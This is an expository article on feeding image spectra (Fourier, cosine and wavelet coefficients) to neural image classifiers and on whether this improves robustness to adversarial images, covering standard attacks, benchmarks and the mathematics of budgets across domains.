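# Frequency-domain inputs in neural networks and robustness to adversarial images

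## Adversarial images and the Fourier transform

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The network usually receives the picture as a grid of pixel values, but the same picture can also be written as a sum of waves of low and high frequency, each with a strength and a position. Some researchers have given networks this second description, the spectrum of the image, instead of the pixels or alongside them. They do this partly for security. Classifiers make mistakes on pictures that someone has altered by a tiny, carefully chosen amount. Many people suspect that these alterations are mostly in the high-frequency waves, where a network given the spectrum might learn to discount them.

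### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered pictures adversarial examples. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They made AlexNet, an object recogniser, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise does much less harm. When they added enough noise to make handwritten digits hardly readable, a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly, while crafted changes about a sixteenth as strong left none correct.

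Croce and Hein (2020) formally define adversarial examples in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to a different class and its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The meaning of the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ depends on the distance measure. Under the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, it limits the change to any single pixel value, and under the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

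Ordinary digital images store each value in 8 bits, as a level from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to eight levels. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes that much of the research uses. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. A perturbation that changes all of them by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the common $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for the same images, so robust accuracies under the two norms are not comparable.

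Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way networks add up their inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. Suppose an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, so the change increases with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the sum grows by about $96m$, as much as if one input of average weight had moved by 96 times its entire range.

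Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

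$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget, and on CIFAR-10 they took steps of two levels within a budget of eight. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and $\Pi$ shrinks the perturbation if its length exceeds the budget.

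### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

PGD uses the network's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the network. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model, including its weights, is called a white-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, assumes attackers have this knowledge by default, because a defence's design cannot reasonably be expected to stay secret. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access trains a substitute network, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on the real target. This works because networks with different architectures or training data often fail on the same altered images, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed.

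Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is always an upper bound, since a better attack may bring down more images. The best-established way to raise it is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues put it in the form that most later work has adopted:

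$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. In practice PGD stands in for the inner maximum, afresh for every batch of images, which makes training several times as expensive. The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured for one such network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight levels, show how much the score depends on the attack:

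| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer, 7-step PGD on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Transfer, 7-step PGD on a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Someone who had run only the last of these tests would have thought the network almost immune.

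Even PGD can make a defence look more robust than it is. A badly chosen step size weakens the attack, and when a network is extremely confident, its gradients can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow (one form of gradient masking). Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that the tester doesn't have to choose them. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image with random square-shaped changes. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop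 was more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack only as the minimum test for any new defence.

An adaptive attack goes beyond the minimum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence has been fully specified, using what is known about that defence and limited only by the agreed budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) developed such attacks against thirteen defences from leading conferences, including one based on a sparse Fourier transform. The designers of almost all thirteen had already run their own adaptive evaluations. The new attacks defeated every defence, and most of the defended networks did no better than undefended ones.

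Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, partly disagree. They think a standard test gives mostly accurate estimates if it covers only certain kinds of model, and they invite adaptive attacks as a supplement. Tramèr and colleagues' stricter view seems safer for a defence that puts an unusual component in front of the network.

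*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 track at 8/255. On average, they classify 87.49% of clean images correctly and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. The standard test has changed little since. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) reports AutoAttack results at 8/255, as does *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies adversarial training that requires less computation.

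### The spectrum of an image

The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, rewrites a grid of pixel values as a grid of wave coefficients. For one colour channel $x$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, define it as

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,\,n} \exp\left(-2\pi i\left[\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right]\right) x(m,n)$$

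Here $m$ counts the rows and $n$ the columns, both starting from 0. The coefficient $F(u,v)$ measures how well the image matches a wave that completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right. At $u=v=0$ the wave is constant, so the coefficient is the sum of all the pixel values. An inverse formula, with the sign in the exponent flipped and a factor of $1/MN$ in front, recovers the original pixels exactly, so the DFT loses no information. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes the DFT quickly, taking a number of steps proportional to $N\log N$ for a signal of length $N$.

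Each coefficient is a complex number, $F = |F|e^{i\phi}$. The magnitude $|F|$ gives the strength of the wave, and the phase $\phi$ gives the position of its crests. Two images can have the same magnitudes and still look different because their waves line up differently.

Plots of a spectrum usually show only magnitudes, on a logarithmic scale because a few coefficients are much larger than the rest. The raw output has the lowest frequencies in the corners of the grid and the highest in the middle, so researchers shift the grid to put the low frequencies at the centre. Points farther from the centre then represent finer detail.

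A low-pass filter keeps the coefficients near the centre, sets the others to zero and transforms the result back into an image, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies and leaves mostly edges and fine texture. Researchers have no agreed border between low and high frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, keep a square whose side is the "bandwidth", while Chen and colleagues keep a circle whose diameter is the bandwidth. On a 32-by-32 image, a low-pass filter of bandwidth 15 keeps 225 of the 1,024 coefficients with the square and 177 with the circle.

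Natural images hold most of their energy in low frequencies because skies, walls and faces change slowly from one pixel to the next, and sharp edges take up little of the picture. Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and, as expected, found the energy concentrated at low frequencies. Random pixel noise, by contrast, spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. They therefore call a change "high-frequency" if it has a larger share of its energy in high frequencies than natural images do.

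The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, is a relative of the DFT that uses only cosines and returns only real numbers. For a row of $N$ pixels it is

$$C(k) = a_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}, \qquad a_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad a_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1$$

To take the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of an image, one applies the one-dimensional transform to the rows and then to the columns. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, takes the DCT of each block and rounds the 64 coefficients, usually rounding high frequencies more coarsely. Classifiers that take frequency inputs often use the same blocks.

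Parseval's identity ties the two descriptions together:

$$\sum_{m,n}|x(m,n)|^2 = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2$$

The sum of squares on the left is the energy of the image. The spectrum has the same energy up to a fixed factor, because the waves in the DFT are orthogonal. (The DCT as scaled above needs no factor.) The DFT is also linear, so the spectrum of an attacked image is the spectrum of the original plus the spectrum of the perturbation. A Euclidean budget on pixels is therefore also a Euclidean budget on coefficients, but an $\ell_\infty$ budget on pixels has no equally simple equivalent.

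### Four pixels by hand

Take a single row of four pixels with grey levels 10, 12, 10, 12, a faint stripe on a dark background. With $N=4$ the DFT multiplies the pixels by powers of $-i$ and adds:

- $F(0) = 10+12+10+12 = 44$
- $F(1) = 10-12i-10+12i = 0$
- $F(2) = 10-12+10-12 = -4$
- $F(3) = 10+12i-10-12i = 0$

The 44 is four times the mean level of 11. The $-4$ is the stripe, at the highest frequency that four pixels can carry.

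Adding the perturbation +1, −1, +1, −1 changes the row to 11, 11, 11, 11, whose DFT is 44, 0, 0, 0. This changes each pixel by one grey level, an eighth of the usual budget, and removes the fine pattern without changing the mean. The perturbation's own DFT is 0, 0, 4, 0, which is the difference between the new and old DFTs, as linearity requires. Its energy is $1+1+1+1=4$ in pixels and $16/4=4$ in the spectrum, in agreement with Parseval's identity.

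A perturbation with the same energy at the lowest frequency changes the row's appearance much less. Adding +1 to every pixel changes the DFT from 44, 0, −4, 0 to 48, 0, −4, 0, which makes the row slightly brighter and leaves the stripe intact. Doubling the first perturbation to +2, −2, +2, −2 gives 12, 10, 12, 10, with DFT 44, 0, 4, 0. This moves the stripe over by one pixel and reverses the phase of its coefficient, but all four magnitudes are the same as in the original row. A network that received only magnitudes could not distinguish this row from the original, though it could detect the loss of the stripe.

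A classifier that relied on the stripe would fail after the one-level change whether it received the four pixels or the four coefficients. But a real network trained on spectra may well rely on different features of the image than one trained on pixels. Training on spectra might therefore make a network harder to fool, or it might only change which perturbation fools it.

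## Ways of feeding a spectrum to a network

A neural network receives an image as a tensor, a block of numbers with a height, a width and some number of channels. A colour photograph with H rows and W columns has the shape H × W × 3, with one channel each for red, green and blue. Convolutional networks, the classic kind of image classifier, slide small filters across the height and width. At each stop a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the results. A spectrum doesn't naturally suit this procedure, so the designer has to choose how to lay out the coefficients and which ones to keep. Five layouts are common:

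| Input | Shape | For a CIFAR-10 image | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with log-magnitude and phase (or real and imaginary parts) as extra channels | H × W × 9 | 32 × 32 × 9 | Nothing |
| Pixels and spectrum in separate branches | H × W × 3, plus H × W × 1 for a greyscale spectrum | 32 × 32 × 3 and 32 × 32 × 1 | Nothing, since the pixels are still there |
| Cosine coefficients of 8-by-8 blocks | H/8 × W/8 × 192 | 4 × 4 × 192 | Nothing, apart from any JPEG rounding |
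| Magnitude only, or phase only | H × W × 3 | 32 × 32 × 3 | The positions of the waves, or their strengths |
| Wavelet sub-bands | H/2 × W/2 × 12 | 16 × 16 × 12 | Nothing |

### Coefficients from JPEG files

Researchers developed the block-wise layout to speed up networks, not to make them more robust. When a computer opens a JPEG file, it recovers the cosine coefficients of each block and then converts them to pixels. In *Faster Neural Networks Straight from JPEG*, Gueguen, Sergeev and colleagues (2018) skipped the conversion and fed the coefficients to a modified version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network.

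JPEG stores one brightness channel and two colour channels, and it usually halves the resolution of the colour channels in each direction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels then yields a 28 × 28 × 64 tensor for brightness (28 blocks per side, 64 coefficients per block) and a 14 × 14 × 64 tensor for each colour channel. Gueguen and colleagues tried seven ways of bringing these tensors to a common size. *Learning in the Frequency Domain* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) kept the colour channels at full resolution, so that H × W × 3 becomes H/8 × W/8 × 192 directly. The result has 1/64 as many positions and 64 times as many channels, so the number of values is unchanged.

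This input is closer to ordinary pixels than it looks. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, write the coefficient of an 8-by-8 block $B$ at frequency $(u,v)$ as

$$D_{u,v}=\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}B_{x,y}\,K^{u,v}_{x,y},\qquad K^{u,v}_{x,y}=\frac{c_u c_v}{4}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $c_0=1/\sqrt2$ and every other $c$ is 1. The weights $K$ are the same for every image and every block. If $p$ is one colour channel, the block in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the pixels $p(8i+x,\,8j+y)$, so

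$$D_{u,v}(i,j)=\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}p(8i+x,\,8j+y)\,K^{u,v}_{x,y}$$

A convolutional layer computes exactly this if its filter is the 8-by-8 grid $K^{u,v}$ and the filter moves eight pixels at a time (a stride of 8). The 64 frequencies need 64 filters, and three colour channels make 192 outputs. On a uniform block of grey level $g$, the filter for $u=v=0$ has weight 1/8 everywhere and returns $8g$, while the other 63 filters return zero. The conversion from red, green and blue to brightness and colour is a weighted sum at each pixel plus a constant, so the same layer can also perform it.

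A network that reads block coefficients is therefore a pixel network with a fixed first layer. To test how much the choice of filters matters, Gueguen and colleagues built a network that takes pixels and has a first layer of 8-by-8 filters with stride 8. When they trained these filters from random values, the network made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on ordinary pixels. It did about as well as their best network on JPEG coefficients when they instead froze the filters at the exact cosine values. The cosine filters evidently work well, but training doesn't easily find them.

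The speed gains were real. Gueguen and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and measured the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses:

| Network | Top-5 error | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on pixels | 7.35% | 208 |
| Most accurate network on coefficients | 6.98% | 268 |
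| Network with about the same error as ResNet-50 | 7.43% | 369 |
| Fastest network on coefficients | 8.98% | 451 |

Some of the time saved comes from dropping early layers, which the smaller grid makes unnecessary. The rest comes from sending half as much data to the graphics processor, which accounted for about a quarter of the gain in the one design where the two effects were measured separately. The timings don't include any time saved by skipping part of the JPEG decoding.

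Xu and colleagues reported a larger gain in accuracy. Their ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly from pixels and 77.2% from all 192 coefficient channels. It also reached 77.2% from just 24 channels, nearly all low-frequency, chosen with the help of trainable gates that switch each channel on or off. The gates rarely let through high frequencies or colour. However, the comparison was unequal, because the coefficients came from photographs of 448 by 448 pixels and the pixel inputs from 224 by 224. Xu and colleagues list an earlier coefficient network with a 28-by-28 grid, the size that 224-by-224 photographs give, at 76.1%, only 0.3 points above pixels. Finer detail can't fully explain the larger gain, because the 24-channel version keeps 14 brightness coefficients per block, about as much detail as a 224-by-224 image has. Perhaps the finer grid of 56 by 56 positions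 helped more than the cosine transform did.

Later studies agree that low frequencies are the most useful, but disagree on how to use the others. Among the hand-picked subsets tested in *CNNs for JPEGs* (2023), the lowest frequencies gave the best results, while *Less is More* (2021) found it better to let the network learn how to combine all the coefficients. The compact input also allows smaller networks. *Rethinking FUN* (2020) cut a ResNet-50 from 25.5 million parameters to 10.4 million. The network does need adapting, though, because ResNets designed for pixels tend to lose accuracy if they receive cosine coefficients directly, according to *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification* (2023).

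For security, the most suggestive of these results is that a classifier can drop seven eighths of its input coefficients without losing accuracy on clean images, because an attacker can't use coefficients that the network doesn't receive.

### The spectrum of a whole image

Block coefficients preserve the layout of the picture, since neighbouring positions in the tensor are neighbouring blocks. In a Fourier transform of the whole image, each coefficient depends on every pixel, and its position in the grid represents a frequency rather than a place in the picture. This causes a problem if the log-magnitude and phase of each colour are stacked on top of the pixels, giving an H × W × 9 tensor. At row 3, column 5, the pixel channels describe a spot near the top left corner, while the spectral channels describe a wave with three cycles down the image and five across. A filter at that position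 adds the two together even though they are unrelated.

Sliding a filter over a spectrum is questionable even when the network gets no pixels. A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere because a cat's ear looks much the same in any corner of a photograph, so the same filter can find it wherever it appears. This usual argument for sharing weights fails for a spectrum, because shifting the image (with wrap-around at the edges) changes only the phases, as with the four-pixel stripe. A 3-by-3 filter combines waves that differ by one cycle, and there is little reason why weights that suit slow waves should also suit fast ones. A designer can avoid the problem by giving each frequency its own weights, but this requires more parameters.

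Frequency coefficients also differ greatly in size. In a 32-by-32 image with an average grey level of 128, the coefficient at frequency zero is 1,024 × 128 = 131,072, while the coefficient of a wave that moves the pixels up and down by one level has a magnitude of 512. Without correction, the mean dominates the input. Taking natural logarithms reduces these values to 11.8 and 6.2 (programs usually add 1 first, because the logarithm of zero is undefined). Xu and colleagues instead normalised each of their 192 channels by its own mean and variance over the training images. This puts weak high frequencies on the same scale as strong low ones, but it magnifies any perturbation in them by the same factor as the signal.

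Phase causes two further problems. First, it is an angle, which software normally reports as a number between −π and π. The angles −3.1 and 3.1 point in almost the same direction, but the network receives two numbers that are 6.2 apart. Second, phase means very little where the magnitude is close to zero. The row of four pixels 10, 12, 10, 12 has $F(1)=0$, which has no phase. Raising the first pixel by one level makes $F(1)=1$, with phase 0, and lowering it by one level makes $F(1)=-1$, with phase π. A change well inside the usual perturbation budget can thus shift the phase of a weak coefficient by π. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine solves the first problem but not the second. Using the real and imaginary parts solves both, since a weak coefficient is then a pair of small numbers, though the mean still needs scaling down.

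Recent examples of stacked channels come from work on one-dimensional signals, where stacking adds frequency information with little extra computation. *HFEMCNet* (2026), which identifies the modulation of radio signals, stacks a signal's two components, 128 samples each, with the magnitudes of their Fourier transforms to form a 4 × 128 × 1 tensor. *CEReBrO* (2025), a network for brain recordings, takes spectrograms, which show how a signal's spectrum changes over time. Magnitudes alone gave a balanced accuracy of 77.0% in detecting abnormal recordings. Adding the phases as further channels gave 76.9% or 76.0%, depending on the channel order, so a network may gain nothing from phase.

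### Separate branches for pixels and spectrum

In a two-branch design, one network processes the pixels, another processes the spectrum, and a final stage combines their outputs. By then each branch has reduced its input to a list of features, so it no longer matters that positions in the image and the spectrum don't correspond. *A Dual-Branch CNN for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Facial Forgeries* (2025) uses a ResNet-50 for the pixels and a smaller ResNet-34 for the Fourier magnitudes of a greyscale copy. *FreqCross* (2025) adds a third branch for how energy is distributed from low to high frequencies. In *Diversity Matters*, Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2026) use two copies of CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. They leave the pixel copy unchanged and retrain the other on magnitude spectra. Each copy produces 1,024 features, and three small layers use the combined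 2,048 to classify the image as real or fake.

All three detect AI-generated images. Generators often build an image by enlarging a coarse one, which can leave regular traces. The spectra in *SpecXNet* (2025), another detector with a spatial and a spectral part, contain radial lines and gaps that natural photographs lack. Small filters may be easier to justify for this task than for object recognition, since a line or an isolated peak is a local pattern in the spectrum. However, *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that a small change to one layer of a generator was enough to remove the traces, which pushed researchers towards using pixels and spectra together. Defending a classifier against an attacker is harder than detecting generated images, because a generator leaves its traces by accident.

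*PhaseCLIP* (Catal, Gumus and Ünlü, 2026) uses a spectral branch to classify satellite and aerial images from a handful of labelled examples. CLIP cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each as a list of 768 numbers. The branch takes the Fourier transform of each patch, averages its magnitudes or phases into 44 frequency bins, converts the result into another 768 numbers and adds them to the list. Like the JPEG blocks, the patches preserve the picture's layout. Similar modules inside the network transform its intermediate features.

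Over five datasets this reached an average accuracy of 84.3%, against 82.4% for a version that used only magnitudes. Catal and colleagues credit the phase for the gain, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. They train the modules on phases for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), then on magnitudes for another 100. The finished modules read only magnitudes, and they have had twice as much training as the magnitude-only version. The averaging also treats phases as ordinary numbers, so two nearly equal angles just on either side of π can average to about 0, which is the opposite direction.

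### Magnitude or phase alone

Keeping only magnitudes or only phases discards close to half of the information. The spectrum of a real-valued image is symmetric: the coefficient at $(-u,-v)$ has the same magnitude as the one at $(u,v)$ and the opposite phase. For one 32-by-32 channel this leaves 514 separate magnitudes and 510 freely varying phases, 1,024 numbers in all, as many as there are pixels. (Four coefficients are their own mirror images. They are always real, so their phase is only a sign.)

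A network that reads only magnitudes can't detect shifts or distinguish an image from the same image rotated by 180 degrees, so a 6 and a 9 are identical to it in many typefaces. A phase-only input keeps the edges but loses contrast and brightness, because neither multiplying all the pixel values by a positive constant nor adding a constant to them changes any phase.

In 1981 Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another and found that people recognise the picture that supplied the phases. Designers of phase inputs often cite this result, though it concerns human perception. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, repeated the experiment on two image classifiers that take pixels. The classifiers gave the label of the phase image only about 14% of the time, but this rose to over 70% when Yıldırım did the swap in the hidden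 layers. Networks therefore seem to rely on something like phase, but in the features they compute rather than in the input image.

Jafarnia-Jahromi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *PPD*, built a phase-only classifier as a defence. They shuffle every image's pixels in the same secret order, take the phases of the shuffled image, and classify them with a small, fully connected network. Each phase has its own weights, so the problem of shared filters doesn't arise. The network classified 96% of clean handwritten digits correctly but only 45% of CIFAR-10 images. The shuffling and the very simple network probably account for much of the shortfall, so this is not a fair measure of what phase alone can do. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues also tried to train a network on phase and magnitude together but did not succeed.

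### Wavelet sub-bands

Wavelets describe an image by local differences at several scales. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels by their average and half their difference. In the row 11, 11, 10, 12, only the right half has a stripe. The averages are 11 and 11 and the half-differences are 0 and −1, so the stripe appears only in the second half-difference, which describes the right half of the row. The Fourier transform of the same row is 44, 1+i, −2, 1−i, which spreads the stripe over the last three coefficients.

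In two dimensions, one step of the wavelet transform produces four sub-bands, each half as high and half as wide as the image. One (usually called LL) is a small blurred copy, and the other three (LH, HL and HH) contain horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. A three-colour image therefore gives 12 channels. Repeating the step on LL separates coarser detail. Each coefficient still corresponds to a location in the image, so ordinary convolution makes sense, but the frequency bands are much broader than with the Fourier or cosine transform. The survey *Efficient High-Resolution Deep Learning* (2022) reports that wavelets can give higher accuracy than cosine coefficients, but that their effect on speed is unclear.

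In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) use wavelets to clean attacked images before classification. Their network adds the three wavelet detail bands together, enlarges the sum to the size of the image and combines it with features from the pixels. It does this at three scales, then outputs a repaired image. Adding the bands loses the direction of the detail, which the network has to recover from the pixels. Pramanick and colleagues saw most of the perturbation in the detail bands but decided against deleting them, because classifiers also use fine detail to recognise clean images.

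### Fourier layers inside pixel networks

Some networks take pixels as input and use a Fourier transform only in their intermediate layers, usually to let distant parts of the image affect each other without many layers of small filters. In *Fast Fourier Convolution*, Chi, Jiang and Mu (2020) apply the transform to a share of each layer's channels and stack the real and imaginary parts, which doubles the number of channels. They then combine the channels separately at each frequency and transform back. Changing one coefficient alters every position in the image, so a single layer can cover the whole image.

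In this design, sending half of the channels through the spectral route raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.8%, but sending all of them through it lowered accuracy to 75.2%.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification*, cut the image into patches, apply a Fourier transform to the resulting grid of features, and multiply each coefficient by its own learned weight before transforming back. This multiplication is equivalent to convolving the grid with a filter as large as the grid itself, so using the Fourier transform reduces the computation without changing what the layer can represent. One of their networks classified 78.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A version of the same size that kept only the real part of the transform, as the earlier language model FNet had done, classified 71.2% correctly.

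Rao and colleagues also attacked a larger version with PGD. It kept 21.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for a similarly sized transformer without Fourier layers and 0.9% for a ResNet-50. Most of its lead over the ResNet-50 can't be due to the Fourier layers, because the transformer without them beat the ResNet-50 by nearly as much.

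## What a change of representation does to an attack

Whichever layout a designer chooses, the attacker still alters an image, and the conversion to a spectrum is only the first step of the classifier. For the Fourier and cosine transforms this step is a matrix multiplication. Stack the pixels into a column $x$ and write the coefficients as $z = Tx$ (for the DFT, the real and imaginary parts become separate entries). If $g$ is the network that reads the coefficients, the complete classifier is

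$$f(x) = g(Tx)$$

A network $g$ that takes the coefficients $z = Tx$ of an image $x$ computes $g(Tx)$, which is a function of the pixels. When $T$ is invertible, any pixel network $f$ can also be written as a coefficient network, $g(z) = f(T^{-1}z)$. In principle, then, a network on coefficients can't be more robust than the best network on pixels.

### The gradient passes through the transform

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The chain rule gives it:

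$$\nabla_x L = T^\top \nabla_z L$$

Suppose a network receives the average $(p+q)/2$ and half-difference $(p-q)/2$ of two neighbouring pixels $p$ and $q$, and the loss rises by 1 per unit of the average and by 3 per unit of the half-difference. The loss then rises by $(1+3)/2 = 2$ per unit of $p$ and by $(1-3)/2 = -1$ per unit of $q$. The attacker raises $p$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowers $q$ by $\varepsilon$, which leaves the average unchanged and increases the loss by $3\varepsilon$. Standard deep-learning software computes these pixel gradients automatically if the transform $T$ is part of the program. If the network receives both the pixels and the spectrum, the pixel gradient is the direct gradient plus $T^\top$ times the spectral gradient, so the attacker has one more term to compute.

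Some designers have tested their defences with attacks that ignored the transform. One sparse Fourier defence keeps an image's largest cosine coefficients, converts them back to pixels and classifies the result. It is meant to stop attackers who change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Its designers built adversarial examples against a classifier without this compression and showed that compressing the images repaired them. They reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels, although 25 are enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by putting the compression and the network into one differentiable program and running an existing attack on the whole. The median attack altered 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

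### The same budget in two domains

The block-wise DCT is orthonormal ($T^\top T = I$), so by Parseval's identity an $\ell_2$ budget is the same in both domains. An $\ell_\infty$ budget differs between them because it is a cube, and the transform rotates the cube so that its corners point in other directions.

The kernel $K^{u,v}$ from the previous section determines how far an attacker can move each coefficient by changing every pixel in a block by $\varepsilon$. A uniform block of grey level $g$ has a mean coefficient of $8g$, so shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves that coefficient by $8\varepsilon$ and leaves the other 63 unchanged. The attacker can move any other coefficient by between $6.6\varepsilon$ and $8\varepsilon$, depending on the coefficient, by matching the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight in the kernel.

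Now suppose that the attacker may instead move each of the 64 coefficients by $\varepsilon_f$. The change to the pixel at $(x,y)$ is largest when every coefficient moves in the direction that helps:

$$\varepsilon_f\sum_{u,v}\left|K^{u,v}_{x,y}\right| = \varepsilon_f\, S_x S_y, \qquad S_x = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}+\frac12\sum_{u=1}^{7}\left|\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\right|$$

For $x=0$ the seven cosines are 0.981, 0.924, 0.831, 0.707, 0.556, 0.383 and 0.195, so $S_0 = 0.354 + 2.289 = 2.643$. Other values of $x$ give the same seven numbers in a different order. The attacker can thus move any one pixel by $2.643^2\,\varepsilon_f \approx 7\varepsilon_f$, though not all of them at once. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.01 allows the following:

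| Within one 8-by-8 block | 0.01 per pixel | 0.01 per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a single pixel | 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) | 0.07 (18 grey levels) |
| Largest change to the mean coefficient | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Largest Euclidean length | 0.08 | 0.08 |

"Robust at 0.01" therefore means different things in the two domains. A network that withstands every coefficient perturbation of up to 0.01 is guaranteed to withstand pixel perturbations only up to 0.01/8, about a third of a grey level. Conversely, one that withstands every pixel perturbation of up to 0.01 is guaranteed to withstand coefficient perturbations only up to 0.0014.

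The meaning of a coefficient budget also depends on how the coefficients are scaled. Liao and colleagues, who attacked their block-coefficient networks in both domains, state that a coefficient budget of 0.003 can change a pixel by up to 0.122. With the scaling used here, the limit would be 0.021, so they probably expressed the budget as a fraction of the coefficients' range. For a Fourier transform of a whole 32-by-32 image, shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves the mean coefficient by $32\varepsilon$ if the transform is orthonormal and by $1{,}024\varepsilon$ if it has no scaling factor.

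An attacker can also use a coefficient budget against an ordinary pixel network. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take the Fourier transform $\hat g$ of the pixel gradient and move every coefficient by the full budget in the direction of its own gradient:

$$\hat\delta_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g_k}{|\hat g_k|}$$

An inverse transform turns the coefficient perturbation $\hat\delta$ into an image perturbation. With a limit of 20/255 per coefficient, this attack reduced the accuracy of leading robust CIFAR-10 models to almost zero. The result is less striking because this limit allows much larger perturbations than usual. With an orthonormal transform, their Euclidean length can reach 4.3, compared with 1.74 under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel.

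### What can still change

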